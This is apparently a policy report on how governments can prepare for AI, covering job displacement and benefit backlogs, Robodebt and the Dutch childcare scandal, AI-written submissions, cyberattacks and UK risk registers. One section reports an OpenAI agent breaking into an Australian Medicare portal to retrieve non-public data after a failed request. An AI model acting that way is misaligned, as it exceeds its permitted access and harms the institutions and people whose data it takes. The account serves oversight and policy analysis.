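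The index is a limited guide to preparedness. It describes occupations, so it can't show that a particular analyst is deep in debt or that a particular receptionist has a large inheritance. It also leaves out the people in the payroll studies who were never hired into an exposed occupation. And it measures adaptive capacity when other employers are hiring, so it would overstate how well people could cope if many lost their jobs at once. A million analysts laid off in the same year would compete for the same vacancies, and many would use up their savings before finding work.

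### How job losses put pressure on the state

Displacement affects a government's finances twice. A worker who loses a job stops paying income tax and begins to claim benefits, so spending rises just as revenue falls. Suppose a country has 30 million workers and 1% of them lose their jobs for a year. Each costs the state £10,000 in benefits and £8,000 in lost tax:

300,000 × (£10,000 + £8,000) = £5.4 billion

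If 10% lose their jobs, the cost is ten times as high, at £54 billion. This is a large sum, but a government that can borrow could raise it.

The benefits agency could also have too few staff to keep up with claims. Suppose it normally receives 40,000 new claims a week and has enough staff to decide 50,000. If the job losses are spread evenly over the year, 1% displacement adds about 6,000 claims a week, which the agency can handle. At 10% displacement, it receives nearly 98,000 claims a week, and its backlog keeps growing.

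| | 1% lose their jobs | 10% lose their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| People who lose their jobs | 300,000 | 3 million |
| Benefits | £3 billion | £30 billion |
| Lost tax | £2.4 billion | £24 billion |
| Total cost | £5.4 billion | £54 billion |
| New claims each week | about 46,000 | about 98,000 |
| Claims waiting after ten weeks | none | about 480,000 |

All the figures are invented, but the contrast between money and staff does not depend on them. The cost grows in proportion to the job losses, while a queue forms only when claims exceed what the staff can process, and then grows for as long as the excess lasts. Someone who applies in the tenth week would wait more than nine weeks for a decision, with no income. The agency could train more caseworkers, but they would need months to learn the rules, and experienced colleagues would have to stop deciding claims to teach them.

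The calculation also leaves out several things that could change the cost. People who lose their wages spend less, so shops and restaurants lose business and may lay off staff. Companies that profit from AI may pay more tax, although a government collects little of this if the profits arise in another country. Most American states also pay regular unemployment insurance for at most 26 weeks, after which the cost moves to other programmes or to the family.

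Some regions would suffer far more than the national average. In November 2026, announced job cuts in the United States were only 6% higher than a year earlier, but Blumenfeld reports that they rose from 1,380 to 15,790 in Ohio and from 105 to 10,362 in Missouri. These figures cover a single month and include cuts with many causes, and one large company can account for much of a state's total. Still, they show that a small national increase can coincide with much larger increases in some states. American states run their own unemployment offices and most must balance their budgets, so a state with heavy job losses may cut other services, perhaps including the retraining colleges, when residents need them most.

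### The benefit backlogs of 2020

At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, American benefits agencies faced something like the 10% case within a few weeks. New unemployment claims rose from a little over 200,000 a week to more than 6 million. Congress quickly approved generous extra payments, so money was not the main shortage.

State computers were a large part of the problem. Many ran on COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that universities had mostly stopped teaching. In the RAND commentary *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, Price (2026) writes that 24 million people lost their jobs and states had to bring COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep the payments running. Price says that without those programmers, aid delivery could have failed widely.

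The old systems also limited what Congress could offer. Legislators wanted to replace each worker's lost wages, but many states could not have calculated a separate top-up for each person, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefit. Many low-paid workers received more than they had earned, while better-paid workers received less. Large numbers of people also waited weeks for any payment.

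During the pandemic, US states relaxed some of their checks to pay unemployment benefits sooner, and criminals filed claims with stolen identities. The US Government Accountability Office, the auditor for Congress, estimated in 2023 that fraud in pandemic unemployment programmes came to between $100 billion and $135 billion. An agency facing the same surge in claims today would also have to deal with AI-generated documents and cloned voices.

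Pandemic job losses came all at once, whereas some economists expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, which would give agencies years to hire and modernise. But most of the 2020 losses were temporary. Restaurants, for example, rehired their waiters when they reopened. A company that has replaced its clerks with software has no such reason to rehire them, so an agency might face a smaller but lasting rise in demand.

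### What trials of worker support found

Governments already have several ways to help people who lose their jobs, and economists have tested most of them. The results for retraining are less encouraging than its popularity with politicians suggests. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson et al., 2017) reported a large randomised trial of the main American programme in 28 areas. Individual help from staff with finding work raised people's earnings. Also offering them money for training did not raise earnings further during the 30-month follow-up. Many people without the offer found other ways to train, so the trial tested extra funding more than training itself.

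Some training does work. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, Katz, Roth, Hendra and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of courses designed around jobs that local employers were trying to fill, and found that participants' earnings rose by more than a tenth. These programmes select applicants carefully and give them a lot of support, which probably helps explain their success but also makes them hard to expand. They were designed for low-wage workers, and nobody has shown that they would help a 50-year-old administrator as much. For a course aimed at people displaced by AI, it would also be hard to choose an occupation that AI won't transform before the students graduate.

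*Wage insurance* pays part of the difference when someone takes a new job at lower pay. The United States offered it to workers over 50 who had lost their jobs to foreign trade, covering half of the loss for up to two years, with a cap of $10,000. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just above and below the age limit. Those eligible went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The programme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit costs. This is about as good a result as any labour programme achieves, though it comes from one group of older workers in an economy with plenty of vacancies.

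With *short-time work*, an employer cuts hours instead of jobs, and the state replaces part of the lost wages. Giupponi and Landais (2023), in *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions*, found that Italy's scheme kept many more people in their jobs during the financial crisis. When the drop in demand was temporary, the scheme was worth its cost because companies didn't have to find and train new staff later. When the drop was lasting, the scheme kept workers at weak companies and made it harder for stronger ones to grow. Most AI displacement would presumably be lasting, so short-time work could give people some time to look for another job but could only delay the loss of their old one.

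Automatic triggers extend or raise benefits when unemployment passes a set level, so workers don't have to wait for legislators to agree. There are no comparable trials of these triggers, but existing rules show how they can fail. Under the basic federal rule in the United States, a state begins to pay extended benefits when at least 5% of workers covered by unemployment insurance are claiming it, and this rate is at least 120% of the average for the same weeks of the two previous years. The second condition is meant to detect sudden recessions. If AI pushed the rate up gradually, from 5.0% to 5.3% and then 5.8% in the third year, that year's rate would be only about 113% of the earlier average, and extended benefits would not begin. States may adopt alternative triggers, but any rule based on claims would still miss graduates who can't find a first job, because they usually lack the earnings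 record needed to claim.

Current preparations leave a serious gap for people starting their careers. The strongest evidence of harm to workers so far is a decline in early-career hiring, but most government programs for absorbing job losses help people who have already lost a job.

### The workforce proposals of 2026

Several organisations have tried to fill such gaps. The most detailed proposals come from a task force convened by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, and the chip company NVIDIA. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026), the task force's final report makes 19 recommendations, including paid residencies for entry-level workers, changes to unemployment insurance, relocation support and training savings accounts that people keep when they change jobs. The task force also wants the Bureau of Labor Statistics to run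 a shared database on AI adoption, hiring and wages.

Of the task force's recommendations, the residencies best match the evidence on young workers. The task force argues that employers hesitate to pay for training because employees may leave before the investment pays off, so a subsidy could get companies to train people they wouldn't otherwise hire. Some of the money would inevitably go to employers who would have hired the trainees anyway.

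Its proposal for "AI-specific adjustment assistance" looks harder to run. American workers who applied for trade assistance had to show that they had lost their jobs because of foreign competition. A similar test for AI would require claims officers to decide whether AI caused each applicant's job loss, when economists with millions of payroll records can't yet answer that question for the whole country. Companies might also stop mentioning AI in their layoff announcements. Supporting anyone who loses a job would avoid disputes over the cause and help people sooner, but it would cost more.

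The task force proposes an AI Prosperity Fund to pay for some of this but doesn't specify how large it should be or how to raise the money. Covering the 10% case would take ten times as much as the 1% case above, so without an amount it is unclear which case the fund is meant to cover.

*Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), from the Washington research institute Brookings, sorts policies into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts". Unemployment insurance, for example, is a buffer. The paper's title suggests that governments should use all four. Another Brookings paper, *Workforce policy for the age of AI*, argues that the effects will be uneven and that governments should respond with targeted policies that can change over time, not sweeping intervention. Manning and Aguirre's figure of 6.1 million vulnerable workers supports targeting, at least while displacement remains modest, but targeting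 makes less sense if a quarter of the workforce needs help.

In *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence*, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, another research organisation, accepts that nobody knows how fast or how large the job losses will be, but argues that this is no excuse for failing to help workers now. The argument is convincing for measures that take years to build and that workers need in any recession, such as reliable benefit systems, but less so for an expensive programme designed around one forecast.

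Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, argues that governments should aim for full employment rather than mainly compensate displaced workers in cash. In an essay that Irwin and Brown describe, he proposes using revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services. Such jobs would give workers more bargaining power than a cheque would. But a government would have to recruit and supervise the workers, and one that already has trouble paying benefits on time might find a large hiring programme even harder to run.

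### What would still work if displacement were fast and very large

If a third of office jobs disappeared within two years, a government could not assume that measures that work for ordinary layoffs would still work. Forecasters disagree about how seriously to take such a scenario, but the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even with mitigation.

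Retraining would be among the first programs to fail, because colleges couldn't expand fast enough and the best courses depend on employers with vacancies. Wage insurance also depends on vacancies, since it pays only people who have found new work. Relocation support would help only if the losses were regional. Short-time work would delay layoffs, but at great expense. Unemployment insurance would do better at first, provided that offices could process the claims, but many people would use up their benefits before finding work.

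Simple cash payments are more robust because officials don't have to decide each claim. In the spring of 2020, while state unemployment offices were struggling, the US tax authority sent one-off payments to tens of millions of households within weeks, using bank details it already held. People missing from its records often waited much longer. To have this option in a future crisis, a government could keep an up-to-date register of who is eligible and how to pay them, and test it on a small scale.

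Flat payments also go to people who don't need them, but this matters less as displacement grows. In the earlier example, paying £10,000 to all 30 million workers would cost £300 billion. That is 100 times the cost of benefits for displaced workers alone when 1% have lost their jobs, 10 times at 10%, and only twice at 50%. By then, a state that relies on taxing wages would have lost much of its revenue. It would have to tax profits or other income more, and such taxes are slow to design.

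Preparing for this scenario could do harm if governments treated it as certain. Price warns that students may refuse to spend years learning a skill they expect AI to replace, and that employers or governments may close training routes into professions they think have no future. If the forecast turns out to be wrong, there won't be enough people to do essential work. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them. If hospitals had followed this advice, they would now be short of radiologists.

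The fall in entry-level hiring suggests that something similar may already have begun, without anyone planning it. Employers still want experienced staff in occupations exposed to AI, but the people with ten years' experience in 2036 will be those who started in 2026. A company can save money by hiring only people trained elsewhere, but this stops working if every company does it.

Price recommends a reserve of critical workers, with public programmes to train people, preserve knowledge and keep skills in use in essential occupations, even where AI now does most of the work. These workers would be needed if AI improved more slowly than expected or if the systems failed. The reserve would cost money every year, and a list of retired experts would not be enough, because people lose skills they don't practise. A benefits agency, for example, might have some caseworkers decide a share of claims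 without AI each week. They would usually be slower than the software, but the agency would still have people who could do the work when claims surged or the software went wrong.

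## How do everyday AI failures and attacks weaken public institutions?

American benefit offices fell behind in 2020 because claims rose faster than staff could process them. A public body can also lose capacity in an ordinary year, when its own software makes bad decisions or someone breaks into its computers. These failures rarely threaten a whole country, but fixing them takes staff and money for years, and people harmed by one may avoid the institution afterwards.

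### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much damage automated decisions can do, even without modern AI. Officials designed a simple averaging rule to catch people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services took a person's yearly earnings from tax records and divided them evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. The department then compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that the report was right, and it demanded money from anyone who couldn't.

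Take a woman who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her tax record shows A$26,000:

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

The rule treats her as having hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work. To clear herself she needs old payslips, possibly from as far back as the 2010–11 tax year. People who claim benefits often have irregular work, so the rule was least accurate for the people it covered.

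The Robodebt scheme raised about A$1.73 billion of illegitimate debts against roughly 433,000 people, an average of A$4,000 each, according to an Australian Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*. The government pursued about 381,000 of those people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, found that Robodebt was a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

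In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that averaging might not be consistent with the law. But the proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal difficulty. After public criticism grew in late 2016, the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The scheme ran for more than two more years, until the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that it did not comply.

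Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues in 2015 and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people. The Ombudsman was independent but relied on the departments under investigation for the facts.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which concern automation in general. It recommended that agencies tell people when software makes decisions about them, give them a clear way to seek a review, and publish the rules so that independent experts can examine them. It also asked the government to require departments to help the Ombudsman, and to consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. Publishing the rules might well have been enough in this case, because anyone who had done seasonal work could have seen that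 dividing annual income by 26 doesn't show what a person earned in each fortnight.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Publishing the rules would have done less in the Netherlands, where the tax authorities used a model whose rules could change without a programmer changing them. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes this self-learning "risk classification model", which the authorities adopted in 2013 to find childcare-benefit applications that might contain errors or fraud. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and people without it received higher risk scores. When the model selected parents, officials suspended their payments and investigated them, but could not see why they had received high scores.

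Even a fairly accurate model selects many innocent people when fraud is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 of 100,000 applicants commit fraud. A model that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else produces:

800 correct flags + 4,950 false flags = 5,750 flags

About six in seven of the flagged families have done nothing wrong. This is tolerable if a flag only prompts someone to look at the file, but the Dutch authorities stopped payments before looking. A self-learning model can also make its own bias worse. If officials mostly investigate foreign parents, most of the errors they find will be in foreign parents' files, and the model may learn from those results to flag foreign parents more often.

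Much of the harm came from the rules around the model. The authorities could demand that parents repay large sums at once over a missing signature or a late contribution to the childcare fees. They also had to recover enough money from people accused of fraud to cover the cost of the anti-fraud work, which gave them an incentive to seize money whether or not the accusation was correct. Some families lost their homes. The scandal brought down the Dutch cabinet in 2021, and by the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 victims, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to questions from the lower house of parliament.

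Amnesty International wants the Netherlands to ban self-learning algorithms from public decisions with legal effects, and to require human rights assessments before and during the use of any such system. An assessment that compared how often Dutch and foreign applicants were wrongly flagged would probably have exposed the discrimination. But it would not have changed the repayment rules, and Amnesty International itself calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal. A government that regulates only the algorithm could still repeat most of what happened using simpler tools, such as a spreadsheet.

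### A fraud model that produced more work than staff could do

In more recent systems, a person usually reviews the software's output before a decision is made. This protects people from false accusations but takes staff time. A 2026 audit by the Australian National Audit Office describes an AI model that Australia's health department used from July 2024 to December 2025 to look for doctors and other providers who were improperly billing Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Staff had to assess each of the model's signals by hand.

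The reviewers couldn't keep up, and the department stopped using the model. By then the model had helped produce eight potential cases, worth an estimated A$5.2 million. The department identified 3,779 cases of fraud and non-compliance in 2024–25, and a 2023 review estimated that improper billing cost between A$1.5 billion and A$3 billion a year. Early checks suggested the model worked. Nobody compared the cost of more reviewers with the money they might have recovered, so it is impossible to say whether dropping the model was right.

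The auditors also found that the department had not properly considered legal risks, privacy, cyber security or the suitability of the data before it deployed the model. Its arrangements for validating and monitoring the model were also deficient. The model predated the government's current rules for AI, and the department has agreed to all three of the audit's recommendations. But the gaps show that even after Robodebt, an agency could deploy a detection system without first establishing whether it was lawful. The consequences were small because there were only eight referrals and a person assessed each one.

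### When AI writes faster than officials can read

The health department could switch off the source of its extra work, but an agency can't do that when the work comes from the public. A person with an AI system can produce a ten-page complaint in a minute, while an official may need an hour to read it and check its claims. The same applies to grant applications, court filings and responses to consultations.

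Nobody can measure the total precisely, because no test reliably distinguishes AI-written text from human writing. Older automated campaigns give some idea of the possible scale. The US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. One college student had sent 7.7 million of the fake comments, using software that invented names and addresses.

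Such crude campaigns are fairly easy to spot because they repeat the same wording. Language models remove this clue. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*, Weiss (2019) used an early model to write 1,001 of the 1,810 comments submitted on a proposed change in Idaho to Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. Volunteers who tried to tell the AI comments from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss withdrew the comments. Language models have become much more capable since then.

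Courts have a related problem, because an invented precedent looks real until someone searches for it. In June 2025, the High Court of England and Wales dealt with two claims involving such precedents in one judgment, *Ayinde v Haringey*. In the first, a claim for about £89 million against a bank, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The claimant had used AI for the research and his solicitor had not checked it. In the second, a homeless man's claim against a London council, the papers cited five cases that the council's lawyers could not find. The homeless man's barrister denied having used AI. Whether or not AI was involved, a council with little money had to pay lawyers to search for judgments that did not exist.

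These cases show that flooding is feasible and that checking costs money, but not how much slower public bodies have become, which would take before-and-after figures on staff hours to measure. Some of the extra text is welcome. A tenant who writes badly may use AI to make a justified complaint she would otherwise have dropped, so a rise in complaints could mean that more people are getting what the law promises them.

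Fees and strict identity checks would reduce the volume of submissions, but would also put off people with little money or no documents. Courts can punish lawyers who cite invented cases, though people who represent themselves are harder to deter. In a public consultation, officials can group similar comments and weigh the arguments rather than count the senders, which makes mass submissions less useful.

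Software can help sort complaints, but an agency should be careful about letting it dismiss them. Complaints are among the main ways an agency learns that its decisions are wrong, and a backlog of 50,000 could easily hide the first few hundred reports of another Robodebt.

Claims for money can also overload public institutions. Services Australia, which pays benefits and Medicare claims, has told the health department that it is worried about medical providers using AI to test whether they can bill one service under several headings. Each claim the AI suggests may be legal, so a fraud check might not catch it, but the total bill could rise. The National Audit Office found that the health department had begun to consider such risks but had not assessed them systematically.

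### Cyberattacks on old systems

Public bodies are also poor at defending the computers that all this work depends on. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) calls the cyber risk to the public sector "critically high". It also says the government will miss the target, set in a 2022 strategy, for every government organisation to withstand known vulnerabilities and methods of attack by 2030.

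An estimated 28% of the British government's technology is "legacy", meaning it is so old that modern security measures often cannot protect it. Inspections also found that many departments lacked basic controls, such as monitoring for intruders, a plan for responding to an attack, and a reliable list of their own equipment, without which they cannot tell which machines need urgent repair.

Attacks quickly affect the public. When criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, testing stopped and hospitals cancelled operations. Ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, has kept council social workers from seeing information about the vulnerable people in their care. An attack in October 2023 took down most of the British Library's online services, and the library was still recovering more than two years later.

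These attacks appear to have used ordinary criminal methods. AI raises the danger because it makes software flaws easier to find, for attackers and defenders alike. In October 2026, well-meaning security researchers used AI to find serious flaws in the programming language PHP, and several Australian government websites went offline for urgent repairs. An agency with old systems and few engineers will struggle if discoveries like this become frequent, because it must install each fix before attackers exploit the flaw.

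The plan's main remedy is a central Government Cyber Unit with more than £210 million, which will set requirements for departments, offer them shared services and coordinate the response to attacks. The plan also creates a cyber profession within government to help recruit and keep specialists. The money is central funding, so departments will still have to pay much of the cost of replacing old systems from their own budgets. The plan estimates that a single faulty software update in 2024 cost the British economy between £1.7 billion and £2.3 billion, at least eight times £210 million. This suggests that even modest success would pay for the unit, though nobody knows how many such losses it will prevent, so the comparison can't show whether the funding is enough.

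The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the plan under Keir Starmer's government, which has since left office. The plan's later stages run past 2029, so its success depends on ministers who did not write it.

### An OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

An AI agent can now breach a government system without anyone intending harm. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. When that failed, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government gave to parliament, to reconstruct what happened next.

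OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the direct damage was small. The delays were more serious:

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | about 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

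OpenAI discovered the breach only in a review of billions of past agent runs. It emailed its warning to a public address for reporting security flaws. Services Australia's staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They spent the following days confirming the flaw. The national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute were among those who waited nine days to be told. Services Australia seems to have had no sign of the intrusion until OpenAI wrote.

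Australia's prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports. The government plans a dedicated AI regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents quickly. New standards would also cover "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026).

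A strict reporting law would have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, when OpenAI had not yet noticed the incident, or the nine days inside the Australian government. Shortening those delays requires better monitoring on both sides and a reporting channel that somebody watches at night. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find skilled people to test models and investigate incidents. The government has not released the full review, so outsiders can't tell whether it has an answer.

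### Dependence on suppliers and loss of skill

In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to software that many organisations ran. The fault was accidental, but it disrupted thousands of services across the United Kingdom and required a response from the whole of government.

Sharing a supplier does not necessarily make failures more frequent. Suppose that ten agencies each use a different supplier, and each supplier has a 5% chance of a serious outage in any year. On average there will be half an agency outage a year:

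10 × 0.05 = 0.5

If all ten agencies use one supplier with the same 5% risk, the average is still 0.5 agency outages a year. But each outage hits all ten at once, about once in 20 years, whereas ten independent suppliers would almost never all fail together. The expected loss is the same if each agency's loss is fixed. In practice, a joint failure is worse because the agencies compete for the same repair specialists and can't take over one another's work. Spreading contracts is not always safer, since a large supplier may well be more reliable than ten small ones. Spreading them makes most sense for services that people can't do without for a day.

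AI could create the same kind of dependence. By April 2026, most of the AI uses that Australia's health department had registered involved one product, the office assistant software Microsoft Copilot. The auditors also warn that AI increasingly comes inside ordinary software, so an agency may depend on a model without choosing to. If the supplier changes the model, the quality of an agency's letters or summaries could change overnight in every office.

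The British plan proposes formal partnerships with the government's largest suppliers, including security requirements, so that the state can bargain as a single customer. This should improve the suppliers' conduct, but it does little for an agency when its software fails. The agency then needs a second supplier or staff who can do the work without the software.

Those staff may be harder to find as AI takes over routine tasks. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found a growth that might become cancer fell from about 28% before the AI was introduced to 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the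 clinics may explain some of the fall. Reading images also differs from deciding benefit claims. Still, the result suggests that skills can decline within months, even among experienced professionals who use them every day.

Caseworkers might lose their skills in a less visible way. A caseworker who approves 200 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to study the next one closely. The agency would then still require a manual check, but the caseworker doing it couldn't notice an error or decide the case alone. Deciding some claims without the software would keep caseworkers in practice, and the agency could compare their decisions with the software's to see how often they differ.

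### Slow correction and lost trust

Robodebt and the Dutch scandal continued for years despite warnings. In the Netherlands, the warnings came from parents, lawyers, journalists, whistle-blowers and the National Ombudsman, and in Australia they came from government lawyers. But both systems existed to recover money, so stopping them would have left somebody's budget short. Warnings are of little use unless someone without a stake in the savings can suspend the system while they investigate.

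Correcting errors also takes much longer than making them, because software can make thousands of decisions a day, while a person has to open each file to correct it. If a caseworker could review five Robodebt cases a day, or about 1,100 a year, 433,000 cases would take nearly 400 people a full year. Australia avoided much of this work by cancelling every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, including any that people really owed.

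The Netherlands chose to assess parents individually, which has been very expensive. By the end of 2025 the government had spent about €6.9 billion on the recovery operation. That is about €158,000 for each recognised victim, though the money also covers help for children and former partners. Parents received about €40,400 on average after a full assessment. The government has budgeted €11.3 billion in total and hopes to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027.

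Even with this money, the operation has been slow. Courts set 17,937 deadlines for it to decide cases, and it missed 14,083 of them, according to the Dutch government's answers to the Tweede Kamer. A quick first check meant to speed things up wrongly turned away many victims a second time. It failed to recognise 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later accepted as victims, about a third of the total.

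Cancelling debts in bulk was quicker than compensating people for the harm. Under the first Robodebt settlement, about 45% of recipients got less than A$100, SBS News reported. A court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who chose a fixed payment are expected to receive it by March 2027, but payments based on individual assessment will start only in mid-2028, almost nine years after the Solicitor-General's advice.

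The Sun's *Australia agrees record 309 million payout for robodebt victims* puts the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion. This appears to include cancelled debts, because the A$1.73 billion of debts, both compensation payments and the costs of the new settlement add up to almost exactly that amount. Much of the total is therefore money the state was never entitled to. The total doesn't include the human cost; the newspaper reports that the royal commission linked the scheme to several suicides.

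The Senate committee found that Robodebt had also made many people less willing to engage with or trust government services. The Dutch government concedes in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) that its actions caused "ongekend onrecht", or unprecedented injustice. Lost trust is hard to price, but it has practical effects. Someone who fears a false debt may not claim a benefit she needs, or may leave the agency's letters unopened, even one offering compensation.

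The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended more face-to-face help, more social workers and real consultation with front-line staff before a new programme starts. These measures would help an agency learn of errors early and give it more staff to handle cases the software cannot. But they cost money every year, and agencies often automate to employ fewer such staff.

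## How do governments rank AI risks, and what do their methods miss?

A government that cannot pay for every safeguard must decide which dangers to prepare for first. Many governments use a risk register, a list of possible emergencies that officials score for likelihood and damage. The United Kingdom has worked on its register for more than two decades and publishes much of it, which makes its method easier to examine than most.

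Britain's Cabinet Office runs a classified exercise called the National Security Risk Assessment. The public version, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July and lists 95 risks. AI has no entry of its own, mostly because of how officials choose, classify and score risks.

### How a risk gets its score

Each risk has a lead department, normally the one that handles the subject day to day. The health department, for example, leads on pandemics. Officials in the lead department write a *reasonable worst case*, which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". They then estimate how likely that scenario is and how much damage it would do, and panels of outside experts challenge the results.

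The likelihood and impact scores both run from 1 to 5. A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, and a 5 means a chance above 25%. The top band starts that low because everything on the register is fairly unlikely. For impact, officials consider seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic damage and disruption to essential services.

The percentages do not all cover the same period. Officials assess accidents and natural hazards over five years, but terrorism, cyberattacks and other malicious acts over two, because malicious threats change faster. This affects the ranking. Suppose an accident and an attack each have a 2% chance of happening in any one year:

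Accident: 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6% over five years

Attack: 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4.0% over two years

The accident scores 4 for likelihood and the attack scores 3, although they are equally likely in any given year.

AI agents are hard to classify as causes of either attacks or accidents. *Risk assessment methodology* (Cabinet Office, 2023) bases the likelihood of an attack on the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. Nobody intended the OpenAI agent's break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, for instance. An assessor could call such a breach an accident because nobody intended it, or an attack because of the methods the agent used, and the choice would change both the likelihood calculation and the time horizon.

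The worst case also depends partly on what officials think the government can cope with. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, a 2021 submission to a House of Lords inquiry, Hilton reported that officials had set the worst case for influenza by what was "reasonable for the NHS to plan for". This makes sense for deciding how many hospital beds to keep, but officials also use these scenarios to compare dangers, and a danger that would overwhelm the health service can then look smaller than it is.

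Impact scores have a ceiling too. On the scale Hilton described, any scenario with more than 1,000 deaths scored 5. Below that, each score covered about five times as many deaths as the one before it, and if the scale had continued this way, Covid-19 would have reached 8 by the end of 2021. A planner who sees only the scores cannot tell a disaster that kills 2,000 people from one that kills two million. In 2026, a pandemic has the same two scores as a major failure of the water supply, though few people would expect them to kill similar numbers.

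At the other end there was a floor. According to Hilton, officials left out scenarios less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. A floor keeps the list to a manageable length, but it takes no account of size. Take a disaster just at that threshold that would kill 10 million people:

10,000,000 × 0.00001 = 100 deaths a year

An accident that killed 100 people every year would have the same expected loss, and no government would ignore it. The 2026 guide does not repeat the figure of 1 in 100,000. Its lowest likelihood band covers everything below 0.2%, so a one-in-a-thousand scenario and a one-in-a-million scenario would get the same likelihood score if both were on the list.

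Hilton objected to the floor mainly because it requires a reasonably accurate estimate. Assessors may have to exclude a danger with no past cases based on a guess. However, the floor does not explain why AI is missing. The lowest estimate in the 2023 forecasting tournament was a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030. Over about eight years, that is roughly 1 in 80,000 a year, which is just above the floor. Almost every other published estimate is higher.

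### AI as a chronic risk

AI is missing from the list because the government classes it as a *chronic risk*, like climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Chronic risks gradually weaken the economy, security or way of life. The government assigns a reasonable worst case and a pair of scores only to *acute risks*, which are sudden emergencies such as a flood or a terrorist attack.

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks. It contains no likelihood scores because the officials who designed it thought scores work less well for lasting, system-wide problems. They used workshops and future scenarios instead. The AI entry discusses biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons. It also covers job losses, including the possibility that automation will reduce income tax receipts. It does not mention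 loss of control over AI systems.

The classification is right for much of this. The fall in hiring of young workers in exposed jobs has no clear starting date, and no emergency service could respond to it. The useful responses are changes to training, tax and benefits, which take years.

The acute list also covers some misuse of AI indirectly. Whenever officials update an acute risk, they must show how AI and other chronic risks make it worse. The 2026 guide gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can speed up and enable less skilled attackers to carry out. If the system works as intended, better AI models should raise the scores for cyberattacks and biological attacks, even without a separate entry for AI.

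Loss of control does not obviously fit under any entry in the register. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked the government whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology already had them in a separate AI risk register (*Artificial Intelligence*, written answer, 2026).

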